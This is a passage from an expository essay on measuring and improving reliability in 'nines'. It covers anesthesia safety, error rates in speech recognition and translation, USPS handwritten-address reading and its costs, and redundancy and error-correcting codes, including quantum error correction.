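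The value of the lives saved is much larger. At $10 million per death prevented, the figure used above for airline safety, cutting deaths due to anesthesia alone from 357 to 34 per million was worth about $3,200 per anesthetic. Another tenfold cut would be worth about $300. Ending all fatal airline crashes would be worth less than a dollar per passenger, so hospitals have far more reason than airlines to pay for another nine.

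Hospitals may still not invest in safer anesthesia. APSF's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* names cost containment as a major reason, and perhaps the main one, why hospitals lacked the best equipment. It adds that anesthetic accidents are so rare in any one hospital that administrators lose interest. Gravenstein worried that administrators would demand proof that each new safety measure pays for itself, even though proving it would require studying millions of patients. A hospital can also save more lives in other areas of care, since anesthesia alone caused only four of the 592 deaths in the US group practice.

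## Errors in speech recognition and machine translation

People who transcribe telephone calls sometimes disagree about which words someone said, though less often than doctors reviewing a death disagree about whether anesthesia caused it. This hardly mattered while speech recognizers made many more mistakes than people did, but it became important by 2016, because the best recognizers then made errors about as often as careful transcribers disagreed with each other.

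### Word error rate

To score a recognizer, researchers line up its output with a transcript made by a person, called the reference. They count substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words), then divide by the number of words in the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "please send the invoice to my sister in New York" and the recognizer writes "please send an invoice to sister in New York today". It replaced "the" with "an", dropped "my" and added "today". Three errors in ten spoken words is a word error rate of 30%, or about half a nine.

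Insertions can push the rate above 100%. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of speech that mixes English and Yoruba, one recognizer got stuck repeating a short phrase and scored 439% on a recording. Another produced a short, wrong transcript of the same recording and scored 100%. Neither recovered the English word the speaker used.

The error rate here also depends on the unit of exposure. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of business speech that switches between languages, gives one recognizer's error rate on mixed Chinese and English as 7.3% of words but 3.1% of characters, a difference of almost 0.4 nines. Counting whole utterances raises the error rate. In a test run by NIST (2000), the best single system had a word error rate of 25.4% but made at least one mistake in 65% of utterances. Errors in speech recognition tend to cluster, like defects on a wafer. If they were independent, more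 than 90% of the utterances in the NIST test, which averaged nearly ten words, would have contained at least one.

### A little over one nine since the 1990s

A traditional recognizer has two main parts. The acoustic model scores how well the recording matches each possible sequence of speech sounds, and the language model scores how plausible each sequence of words is. The program then searches for the words that maximize

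P(sound | words) × P(words)

A common phrase can therefore beat an odd one that matches the sound slightly better.

As recognizers mastered easier kinds of speech, researchers moved to harder ones, from small-vocabulary commands to newspaper articles read aloud, then broadcast news and finally telephone conversations. Progress on a new task could be quick. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate on news broadcasts had fallen from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year, a pace of about 13 years per nine.

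The best-known test of conversational speech recognition uses Switchboard, a collection of American phone calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-Latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, report that early statistical recognizers got more than half the words wrong in conversations like these. Improvement was fast at first. Peskin, Gillick and colleagues, in *Progress in Recognizing Conversational Telephone Speech*, describe how Dragon Systems, a maker of dictation software, cut its error rate by roughly ten percentage points in one year.

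NIST's test from March 2000 allows a fair comparison over two decades because researchers kept using the same recordings. Half the words come from Switchboard and half from CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives.

| Year | Best system | Switchboard | CallHome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge University | | | 25.4% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
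| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

The average error rate fell 4.6-fold in 21 years, which is 0.66 nines, or 32 years per nine. Even the drop from error rates of over 50% in the 1990s to 4.3% on Switchboard alone is little more than one nine in 25 to 30 years.

Most of the recent improvement came in a few years. CallHome usually produces between 1.6 and 1.9 times as many errors as Switchboard, so the best error rate on Switchboard in 2000 was probably around 18%. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, give 14% as the level "just a few years" earlier. If that was the best result in 2011, when deep neural networks began to replace older acoustic models, the pace changed like this:

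| Period | Switchboard error | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | About 18% to 14% | About 100 |
| 2011–2016 | 14% to 5.8% | 14 |
| 2016–2021 | 5.8% to 4.3% | 35 |

The first two rows depend on estimates, but a small error in either would not remove the contrast. Speech recognition accuracy barely improved for a decade, rose sharply when the method changed, and then rose more slowly.

The jump consisted of many smaller ones. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describe how Microsoft built its record system, and their results show roughly what each change contributed on Switchboard:

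| Change | Error afterwards | Nines added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep network (starting point) | 13.4% | |
| Much deeper network that looks for local patterns in the sound | 11.1% | 0.08 |
| Adjustment for each speaker's voice | 10.0% | 0.05 |
| Training on whole sequences of sounds | 8.6% | 0.07 |
| Neural language models | 6.6% | 0.11 |
| Several recognizers combined | 5.8% | 0.06 |

Together these changes added a little over a third of a nine. The language models, which don't process sound, contributed the most.

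### Claims of human parity

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clearly read speech. On strings of spoken digits, the best machine had an error rate of 0.72%, compared with 0.009% for attentive listeners, a gap of 1.9 nines.

Researchers commonly quoted a human error rate of 4% for transcribing conversations, but Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a "personal communication" with no published data. They measured human error themselves by adding the test recordings to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a transcription company. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript, and neither knew it was a test. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, so the company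 claimed human parity.

Saon and colleagues at IBM repeated the measurement with more effort, choosing transcribers with good records and teaching them the rules behind the reference transcripts. Three people worked independently, spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system, at 5.5% and 10.3%, was close to human performance on Switchboard but far behind on CallHome.

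Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggested that IBM's transcribers may have done so much better on CallHome because they could hear the entire conversation, whereas Microsoft's heard it in fragments. People could presumably do even better if more of them worked on each call or discussed their disagreements. Human error depends on how much one pays for the transcript, so whether a system has reached human parity depends on which transcribers it is compared with.

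Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appeared in the training data, so a recognizer could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 7.5% on them, against 5.9% on the familiar speakers. But human transcribers, who had never trained on any of the voices, showed a similar gap, with 7.7% against 6.0%. The four were apparently harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure.

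The recognizer's mistakes were hard to tell from a person's. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors chose correctly in 53% of 353 attempts, not significantly better than guessing. But the recognizer often confused "uh", which a speaker uses to keep talking, with "uh-huh", which a listener uses to encourage the speaker to go on, and people rarely made that mistake.

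In 2017 Microsoft announced a further cut of about 12%, which would bring its Switchboard error to 5.1%, the same as IBM's best human transcriber. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported 4.3% in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, and matched the best transcriber on CallHome as well. They warned against reading too much into the Switchboard result because they had tuned some settings on the test recordings and the human error rate might have been an overestimate.

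### When the reference is wrong

A recognizer that gets every word right will still lose points wherever the reference is wrong. If the two kinds of error rarely fall on the same word,

measured error ≈ real error + reference error

If 2% of the words in the reference are wrong, each nine of real reliability that a system adds raises its test score less than the one before.

| Real error | Measured error | Nines visible on the test |
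|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | |
| 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.55 |
| 0.08% | 2.08% | 0.13 |
| 0.008% | 2.008% | 0.02 |

The figure of 2% is realistic for Switchboard. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts and rescored the same output from six recognizers. The corrections lowered every system's error rate by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. This removed 15% of the worst system's errors and 38% of the best one's, as the formula predicts.

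Misheard words were a minority of the errors in the reference. A script had automatically expanded every contraction, so a recognizer that correctly wrote "I'm" could lose points for not writing "I am". Faria and colleagues also stopped penalizing systems for their handling of "um" and "uh-huh". With all these changes, IBM's record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, a gain of 0.27 nines from better scoring alone. At the recent pace on Switchboard, a research team would need more than nine years to make a gain that size.

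The new scoring also supports a stronger claim of parity. The two best commercial transcription services, both staffed by people, had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, roughly twice that of IBM's system, while commercial recognizers ranged from 4.5% to 9.7%. People still had an advantage over the commercial recognizers in that they tended to leave words out instead of writing down wrong ones. About 97% of the words in the human transcripts were correct, compared with 93% to 96% for the commercial recognizers and 98% for IBM's system.

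Errors in training data do less harm than errors in test data. According to Xiong and colleagues, most of Microsoft's training transcripts were made with a quick transcription method, and two people using that method disagree on 9.6% of words. The system trained on those transcripts still differed from the reference transcript on only 5.8% of words. A model can learn the right word from thousands of examples even if some are mislabeled, but a test compares each word with a single label.

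### Outside the benchmark

A speech recognizer can lose much of its gain in accuracy when it is used on a different kind of recording. IBM's system had a word error rate of 4.3% on Switchboard but 9.0% on the hardest of the other tests Tüske and colleagues tried, which were also telephone speech. That is a loss of 0.3 nines. In two of the CallHome recordings, a second person talks at the same end of the line. Microsoft's system treated each end as a single speaker, and it got 38% and 65% of those second speakers' words wrong.

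Researchers also usually cut the test recordings into short utterances before giving them to a recognizer, which a customer with a recorded phone call can't easily do. When Faria and colleagues gave Google's commercial recognizer the uncut five-minute recordings, its error rate rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Lippmann found in 1997 that noise and changes in the microphone or telephone line reduce machines' accuracy more than people's. A distant microphone picks up echo and other people's voices. Researchers who record in noisy or echoing rooms often place a second microphone close to the speaker, so the person writing the reference transcript has a cleaner recording than the recognizer does.

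Newer tests therefore cover more kinds of speech. As of March 2026, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) had compared 86 models from 26 organizations on 12 sets of recordings, including long recordings and several European languages. The paper argues that no single set of recordings is enough and that no model is best at everything.

*CoSE-E* gives some recent error rates for speech in which people switch between English and another language. Scribe-v2, from the company ElevenLabs, had the following results:

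| Language mixed with English | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.2% |
| German | 2.7% |
| French | 3.1% |
| Canadian French | 4.1% |
| Chinese | 7.3% |

Voxtral, an openly released model, had error rates of 4.9% to 8.1% on the four European pairs. The gap between the two kinds of French may partly reflect accent, though the recordings also differ. These rates can't extend the Switchboard series because the test is different, but they show that a leading commercial recognizer can range from 1.1 to 1.7 nines in the same year, depending on who is speaking.

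Human transcription error varies just as widely. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) puts it at roughly 1.3% to 6.3% for English news, interviews and meetings, and 6.1% to 9.5% for Chinese.

The latest recognizers also fail in new ways. Many generate text much as a chatbot does, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that such models frequently translated or summarized Yoruba sentences instead of transcribing them. An older recognizer would have produced nonsense, which is easier to spot than a fluent paraphrase.

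### Counting mistakes in a translation

Machine translation has no simple equivalent of word error rate, because a sentence can have many good translations, whereas a recording has more or less one correct transcript. For years, researchers mostly relied on BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also appear in a human one. If the human wrote "the shop closes at nine" and the machine writes "the store shuts at 9", the machine's translation scores low even though it is good. A low BLEU score may therefore mean that a translation is wrong or only that it differs from the human one. Since BLEU doesn't count failures, we can't convert it into nines.

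Human annotators can count mistakes directly. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains the most detailed method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks the exact words that are wrong, labels the type of error (such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style), and rates its severity. Researchers convert the ratings to penalty points and add them up.

If a translation loses five points for each major error and one for each minor error, one major error lowers the score as much as five minor ones, even if the major error reverses the meaning of a contract. To calculate nines of reliability, researchers would have to count something like major errors per thousand words and keep the definition of "major" fixed for years.

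They have instead kept improving the method, which makes long comparisons hard. The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs an annual contest between translation systems. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes three kinds of rating in its data from 2015 to 2024:

- Direct assessment, used until 2023, asked mostly non-expert raters for a score from 0 to 100.
- MQM ratings began in 2020, but only for a few pairs of languages.
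- In 2024, WMT introduced a hybrid in which experts mark errors and also give an overall score.

Annotators disagree about translations as well. To allow for this, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used a new test set in which two professionals independently marked every passage, along with older WMT data that had three sets of marks per passage.

In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached human parity, because raters comparing individual sentences found no significant difference in quality. Samuel Läubli and colleagues replied that the result depended on judging each sentence alone. When they showed professional translators whole documents, the translators preferred the human version. A system might translate the same company's name in two ways, or choose "he" for a woman introduced a paragraph earlier,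 and each sentence would still look fine by itself.

WMT's organizers remain cautious about the systems based on large language models that have since become dominant. Their 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", and their 2024 report said that machine translation "is not solved yet", according to the references in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). Their 2025 report called for an end to testing on easy material.

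Automatic scores can't replace human ones yet, partly because developers can optimize for them, for example by generating many candidate translations and submitting the one that an automatic metric scores highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favor systems that did this, and said that human ratings would replace it.

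Translation has clearly improved, but nobody seems to have published a series of error rates from which to calculate years per nine.

### Data, computing power and better methods

Machine-learning researchers often find that a model's error falls as a fixed power of the amount of training data or computation. The formula has the same form as Duane's, with hours of training speech in place of hours of use. Microsoft and IBM both reported results for training on about 300 and 2,000 hours of speech, which allow a rough estimate of the slope.

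| Test | Error with 300 hours | Error with 2,000 hours | Slope | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2016, Switchboard | 7.7% | 6.6% | 0.08 | 5,000 times as much |
| Microsoft 2016, CallHome | 17.0% | 12.5% | 0.16 | 72 times |
| IBM 2021, Switchboard | 5.0% | 4.3% | 0.08 | 6,000 times |
| IBM 2021, CallHome | 10.0% | 6.8% | 0.20 | 30 times |

Two points aren't enough to prove that the curve is a power law, and extending it this far is risky. But all four slopes are well below the 0.3 to 0.6 that NIST gives for most reliability tests. Even at the highest of the four, adding a nine would take about 80,000 times as much speech. Microsoft would have needed ten million hours of speech, or more than 1,000 years of continuous talking, to halve its error on Switchboard.

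The Switchboard figures are probably too pessimistic, because mistakes in the reference transcripts hide part of the gain. If we subtract two percentage points from both of Microsoft's results, the factor drops from 5,000 to about 460. That is still a lot of speech, but a faulty test can make the next improvement seem to need ten times as much as it does.

Better methods reduced the need for data. With 300 hours of training speech, Microsoft's single recognizer had an error rate of 17.0% on CallHome in 2016, and IBM's best single recognizer had 11.2% in 2021. At the rate Microsoft's errors fell with more training data, the same improvement would have taken 13 times as much speech.

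The computing power needed for an improvement also depended on the method. In Microsoft's tests, the very deep network in the table of changes took 50 times as long to train per hour of speech as the plain one, and lowered the error rate from 13.4% to 11.1%. A different design, which processes sound in order and stores information about what came before and after, took less than twice as long to train as the plain network and reached 10.3%. None of these papers reports the total computation needed to halve the error rate, and this comparison suggests that no single number would apply to all designs.

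Customers don't seem to have paid more for the extra accuracy. When Faria and colleagues ran their test in early 2022, Microsoft's commercial recognizer cost 3.3 cents a minute and had an error rate of 4.5%. A human service with a slightly higher error rate cost $1.25 a minute.

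## Machine reading of postal addresses

Unlike a speech recognizer, which usually produces a transcript even when the recording is unclear, a mail-sorting machine can reject a letter and pass it to a person. Rejecting more letters can lower the machine's error rate even if it reads no better, so the error rate means little without the reject rate, the share of letters it rejects.

The US Postal Service (USPS) spent years teaching machines to read handwriting. Unlike most of the other industries, it recorded how much it expected each improvement to cost and save.

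### How a machine reads an address

A camera photographs the front of the letter, and software looks for the block of text that contains the delivery address, which it can fail to find. "You would be surprised where you find the address on some mail," a USPS manager told Mayer (1999), in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. Other programs then recognize the characters and words and search a directory of addresses, as SRI's *Postal address recognition* describes. If they find a match, the machine prints a barcode for that exact delivery point, so later machines need to read only the barcode.

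The directory helps the machine read addresses despite a lot of bad handwriting. If a machine reads each handwritten digit correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five digits of a ZIP code right only 77% of the time. But if the last digit could be a 1 or a 7, and only the area ending in 7 has a 482 Linden Street, the machine can choose the 7 without reading the digit any better. A clear ZIP code also helps with the street, because a scrawled word only has to look more like "Linden" than like the other street names in that area. If the parts of the address contradict each other, the machine can reject the letter.

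### Right, wrong or rejected

Each letter has three possible outcomes: the machine reads it correctly, misreads it or rejects it. C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a machine should reject. His rule is to reject if the chance that the best reading is wrong exceeds

extra cost of a rejection / extra cost of an error

According to an undated USPS press release, sorting 1,000 letters costs more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine, so each letter the machine rejects for hand sorting costs about 5 cents more. Suppose a misread letter costs an extra 50 cents because someone has to send it back and sort it again. The expected cost of accepting a doubtful letter is then 50 cents times the chance of an error, compared with 5 cents for rejecting it, so the machine should reject any letter it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

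In an invented batch of 1,000 letters, the machine assigns 99.9% confidence to its address readings for 600 letters, 98% for 200, 80% for 100 and 50% for the last 100.

| Letters rejected | Expected errors | Nines among accepted letters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 1.1 | $42.30 |
| 100 | 24.6 | 1.6 | $22.30 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 2.2 | $17.30 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 3.0 | $25.30 |

The machine reads equally well in every row. Rejecting 40% of the mail gains almost two nines, but rejecting 20% costs the least, as Chow's rule predicts. If an error cost $5 instead of 50 cents, the machine should accept only letters with less than a 1% chance of error, so a tenfold increase in the cost of an error requires one more nine of confidence.

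The rule works only if the machine's confidence is accurate. This simple version also assumes that clerks never make mistakes. USPS's *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests* (1991–2000), a set of investment papers, reports that an average of 2% of the mail was missorted at the first 25 sites where clerks keyed in addresses from images. If clerks get 2% of rejected letters wrong, both limits rise by two percentage points, from 10% to 12% and from 1% to 3%, so the machine should accept some letters that it would reject if clerks made no mistakes.

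### Reading bank checks

Banks face the same choice when a machine reads the amount on a check, but they have no directory of valid amounts to compare the reading with. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) tested a neural network system on 646 machine-printed business checks and compared it with the system it replaced.

| System | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
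|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New | 82% | 17% | 1% |

The new system cut rejections by almost half, a gain of 0.26 nines, while the share of wrong readings stayed at about 1%. The researchers reported that banks considered a check reader worth buying once it could read half of all checks with less than 1% error, even if it rejected the rest.

### Clerks at a distance

A fast sorting machine handles about 28,000 letters an hour, or eight a second, which leaves little time for a difficult address. In the 1990s USPS built a system that allowed more time. The sorting machine stored an image of each letter it couldn't read, printed an identification code on the back of the envelope and set the letter aside. A separate computer then tried to read the image using slower methods designed for handwriting.

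If that failed too, a clerk at a remote encoding center, sometimes in another state, looked at the image and typed in the address. The system sent the result back to the sorting plant, where another machine recognized the envelope by its code and printed the barcode.

Computers also saved clerks work when they could read only part of an address. If the computer had read the ZIP code, for instance, the clerk needed to type only the street address. In tests in 1992 and 1993, the better computers read the full address on about 15% of the images and part of it on another 46%, which together reduced the clerks' work by more than a quarter.

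By 1998 the centers employed over 25,000 people and cost nearly $600 million a year. They processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013), so each image cost about 3 cents. That was less than the extra cost of sorting a letter by hand. Because rejections are cheaper, the limit in our first example falls from 10% to about 6%, so the machine should reject more letters.

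### From 2% to 98%

The table follows the share of handwritten addresses that machines could read without a clerk.

| Date | Read | Not read | Years per nine since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | Under 2% | Over 98% | |
| October 1997 | 25% | 75% | 6 |
| June 1999 | 57% | 43% | 7 |
| February 2013 | Nearly 98% | About 2% | 10 |

The unread share fell about 49-fold in 16 years, or one nine every nine or ten years. The rise from 57% to 98% of addresses read added 1.3 nines, while the earlier rise from 2% to 57%, though larger in percentage points, added less than 0.4.

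Other sources roughly agree. Mayer gives 53% for July 1999, and an undated article in Tech Monitor gives 86%, which would fit between the last two rows.

Progress seems to have slowed since 2013. Machines could already read 99.5% of printed addresses that year, so the rate for all letters was probably around 99%. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) also says that about 99% of addresses are readable, though that figure may include packages. At the Salt Lake City sorting plant, about 75,000 of three million letters a day (2.5%) still go to the encoding center, according to CBS News' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting*.

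All these figures count the letters that machines accepted, including any they misread. USPS doesn't seem to have published a series of measured error rates. In 1994 it allowed its new computers to get the first five digits of the code wrong on at most 2% of letters and the remaining digits wrong on at most 4%. The competing machines had met these limits in tests. A later program aimed to cut errors by up to half, which would add at most 0.3 nines.

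Rejections are easy to count because each one goes to a clerk. To count errors, someone has to determine the right answer for a large sample of letters, which *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* calls extremely expensive. But errors matter more as rejections become rare. If machines still misread 2% of handwritten letters in 2013, errors were as common as rejections and probably cost more. There were also fewer clerks to notice them. USPS had warned in 1992 that clerks caught most of the computers' mistakes and that a system without clerks would miss them.

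### Closing the centers

USPS planned from the start to phase out the encoding centers, according to its *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009). It closed 30 of the original 55 between September 1999 and the end of 2001 (*2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001)). Two were left by early 2013, and only the Salt Lake City center has remained since 2014.

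In 1998 an average center cost about $11 million a year, and USPS expected to save about $3.6 million a year for each additional percentage point of handwritten mail that machines could read. A gain of three points would therefore save about the annual cost of one center.

USPS planned to raise the handwritten read rate from 25% in early 1998 to 75% by late 2000. That increase would have let it close about 16 centers. The other closures in that period probably resulted from better reading of printed addresses and the merging of half-empty centers.

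The number of images fell more slowly than the share of handwriting that machines couldn't read. The last two centers processed 2.4 billion images in the year before February 2013, only an eightfold drop from 1997, even though people were also writing fewer letters by hand. This was partly because the centers took on other work, such as packages and mail for people who had moved.

### Paying by the point

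For the first improvement, USPS planned in 1994 to spend $9.4 million on 29 computers, which it expected to save $42.7 million a year by 1997. The $9.4 million did not include the cost of developing the computers.

For the 1998 upgrade, USPS offered its contractor up to $4 million for each point of improvement in the handwritten read rate. If an early test showed a gain of less than 8.3 points, USPS would owe no more than $15 million. The contract also prohibited any increase in the error rate. Otherwise, the contractor could have raised the read rate by accepting more doubtful letters. The plan for 2000 offered up to $20 million for reducing errors, provided the read rate didn't fall, so a contractor couldn't earn the money by rejecting more letters.

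The next table compares the planned cost of three upgrades. The 1999 figures come from Mayer and use the maximum value of the contract.

| Plan | Planned fall in unread mail | Planned cost | Cost per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Handwritten letters, 75% to 50% | $166 million | $950 million |
| 1999 | Handwritten letters, 47% to 20% | $154 million | $410 million |
| 2000 | All letters, 18% to 12% | $111 million | $630 million |

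USPS's own papers give a smaller improvement for the 1999 upgrade, from 57% read to 75%, which would raise its cost to about $650 million per nine. Either way, the second upgrade for handwriting was expected to cost less per nine than the first, and it may have benefited from equipment USPS had already bought. The 2000 plan isn't directly comparable because it covered printed mail too.

The expected cost per letter was steadier. In both 1998 and 2000, USPS expected to invest about 5 cents for each additional letter its machines would read in a year. Managers wrote these forecasts to win funding, so the actual costs may have differed. However, a USPS vice president later claimed that such programs had a record of exceeding their expected savings.

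Some of an upgrade's costs stay the same however few letters it adds. The 1998 plan included about $62 million in such fixed costs, largely because USPS had to install equipment at 254 sites. If the cost were proportional to the number of letters added, each nine would cost a tenth as much as the last, because it would add only a tenth as many letters.

These fixed costs eventually make further upgrades unprofitable. USPS required a 20% return on investments of this kind. To earn that return, the 1998 upgrade had to read at least 8.3% more of the handwritten mail, and the 2000 upgrade at least 2.44% more of all letters. Each target meant reading roughly a billion more letters a year.

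In 2024 the Salt Lake City center received about 2.3 million images a day, or 840 million a year. At the old prices, even a machine that read every image would have fallen short of the required return. Computers have become cheaper and wages have risen, so the break-even point has probably moved. Still, the possible savings are now small. The center has a little over 730 employees, and even at three times the 1998 cost per employee it would cost about $53 million a year, compared with the $89 million that the 1998 upgrade alone was supposed to save.

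The remaining mail is also unusually hard to read, since Salt Lake City took over some of the most difficult work from the centers that closed. In 1999 another USPS manager, John Rapp, told Mayer that the centers might never become obsolete, because there could always be some mail that computers couldn't read.

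## Redundancy and error correction compared with better parts

Engineers can make a system more reliable by making each part fail less often, or by arranging unreliable parts so that the whole keeps working when some of them fail. For example, a mail-sorting machine can use the street to settle a doubtful ZIP code instead of reading each digit more accurately. Redundancy can add nines very quickly, but only if the parts don't all fail at once.

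### Voting among three

Suppose three machines do the same job, each is wrong with probability p, and a voter takes the majority answer. The system fails if exactly two machines are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

failure rate = 3p² − 2p³

The same reasoning for five machines gives 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵.

| One machine | Majority of three | Majority of five |
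|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.000001% |

Better parts add more nines when machines vote. Cutting each machine's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% adds one nine to a single machine, two to a voting group of three and three to a voting group of five. Voting helps much less when the machines are unreliable, and it doesn't help if each one is wrong half the time.

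Bell's paired processors had to run tests to find out which of them was wrong. A third machine usually settles that by vote.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The voter can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics*, a set of lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how reliable a computer could be if every part, including the voters, went wrong with the same probability ε. If each of a voter's three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

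ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

In a long calculation, each voter's output becomes an input to the next. If ε is below one-sixth, the error rate settles slightly above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of about 10%. If ε is above one-sixth, errors build up at every stage until the output is no better than a coin toss, however many copies the designer adds.

A failure rate of one-sixth is the limit in the most favorable case. Von Neumann's first method could protect any circuit only if the parts failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps long would have needed more parts than there are electrons in the universe, by his estimate.

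His second method replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, another set of parts shuffles and recombines the wires, which brings a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on. This works if parts fail less than about 1.07% of the time. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 0.5% and an editor's recalculation of von Neumann's figures.

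| Wires per bundle | Chance of a malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 34 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 325 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3.4 billion |

Each further nine takes another 1,000 to 1,200 wires per bundle, so each nine requires a nearly constant amount of extra hardware, as in Karpathy's rule. But von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the parts of his day. Making the bundles in such a computer 25% larger would have made it 1,600 times as reliable.

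### Correcting errors without full copies

Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published a much cheaper way to protect stored or transmitted data in 1950. Instead of copying every bit (a 0 or a 1) three times, his method adds a few check bits, each covering a different group of positions. One version puts four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
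- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The sender sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones, and the receiver counts the ones in each group again. If one bit has flipped, the numbers assigned to the failed checks add up to that bit's position.

To send 1011, for example, the sender transmits 0110011. Suppose the sixth bit flips and 0110001 arrives. Check 1 passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail. The numbers of the failed checks add up to six, so the receiver flips the sixth bit back.

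Two flipped bits defeat the code, because the receiver then "corrects" the wrong position. If each bit flips independently 0.1% of the time, four unprotected bits contain an error 0.4% of the time, while the seven-bit block fails about 0.002% of the time, so the three extra bits add 2.3 nines. Sending every bit three times and voting would lower the failure rate slightly further, to 0.0012%, but would take eight extra bits.

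Longer blocks need proportionally fewer check bits, and seven are enough to protect 120 data bits. But a longer block is more likely to contain two errors, so the gain shrinks to 1.2 nines at the same flip rate.

### Error correction in a quantum computer

Quantum computers need error correction because their basic units, qubits, are fragile. In 2024 the best large machines had only recently reached 99.9% reliability for operations on two qubits, while many useful calculations need error rates below one in ten billion.

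Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports tests of its Willow chip. The surface code stores one "logical" qubit in a square grid of physical qubits. About half the physical qubits hold the data, and the rest repeatedly check groups of neighbors for errors, somewhat like Hamming's check bits. A grid with code distance d uses 2d² − 1 qubits and can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at once. Distances usually go up in steps of two, from 3 to 5 to 7.

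If p is the error rate of the physical qubits, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Below the threshold, each step up in code distance cuts the logical error rate by about the same factor. Above it, encoding adds more errors than it corrects, as the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between 0.5% and 1.14% per operation. Von Neumann's limits for a very different kind of machine, 0.73% and 1.07%, fall in the same range.

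Google measured a 2.14-fold reduction in the logical error rate per step, so adding a nine takes about three steps. At distance 7, the logical error rate was 0.143% per cycle, with each cycle lasting about a millionth of a second. The logical qubit used 101 physical qubits, including four that remove one kind of error, and lasted 2.4 times as long as the best of them, a gain of less than 0.4 nines.

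Larger grids would do better. The last three rows below extend the measured trend, leaving out the four extra qubits.

| Code distance | Physical qubits | Logical error per cycle | Extra qubits for this nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97 | 0.14% | |
| 13 | 337 | 0.015% | 240 |
| 19 | 721 | 0.0015% | 384 |
| 25 | 1,249 | 0.00015% | 528 |

Each additional nine takes more qubits than the last, but far fewer than ten times as many. Google's team estimates that reaching an error rate of one per million cycles would take 1,457 physical qubits.

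According to Google's team, halving the physical error rate would make a 1,457-qubit grid about four nines more reliable. Getting the same improvement from a bigger grid would require a code distance of 53 and 5,617 qubits, almost four times as many.

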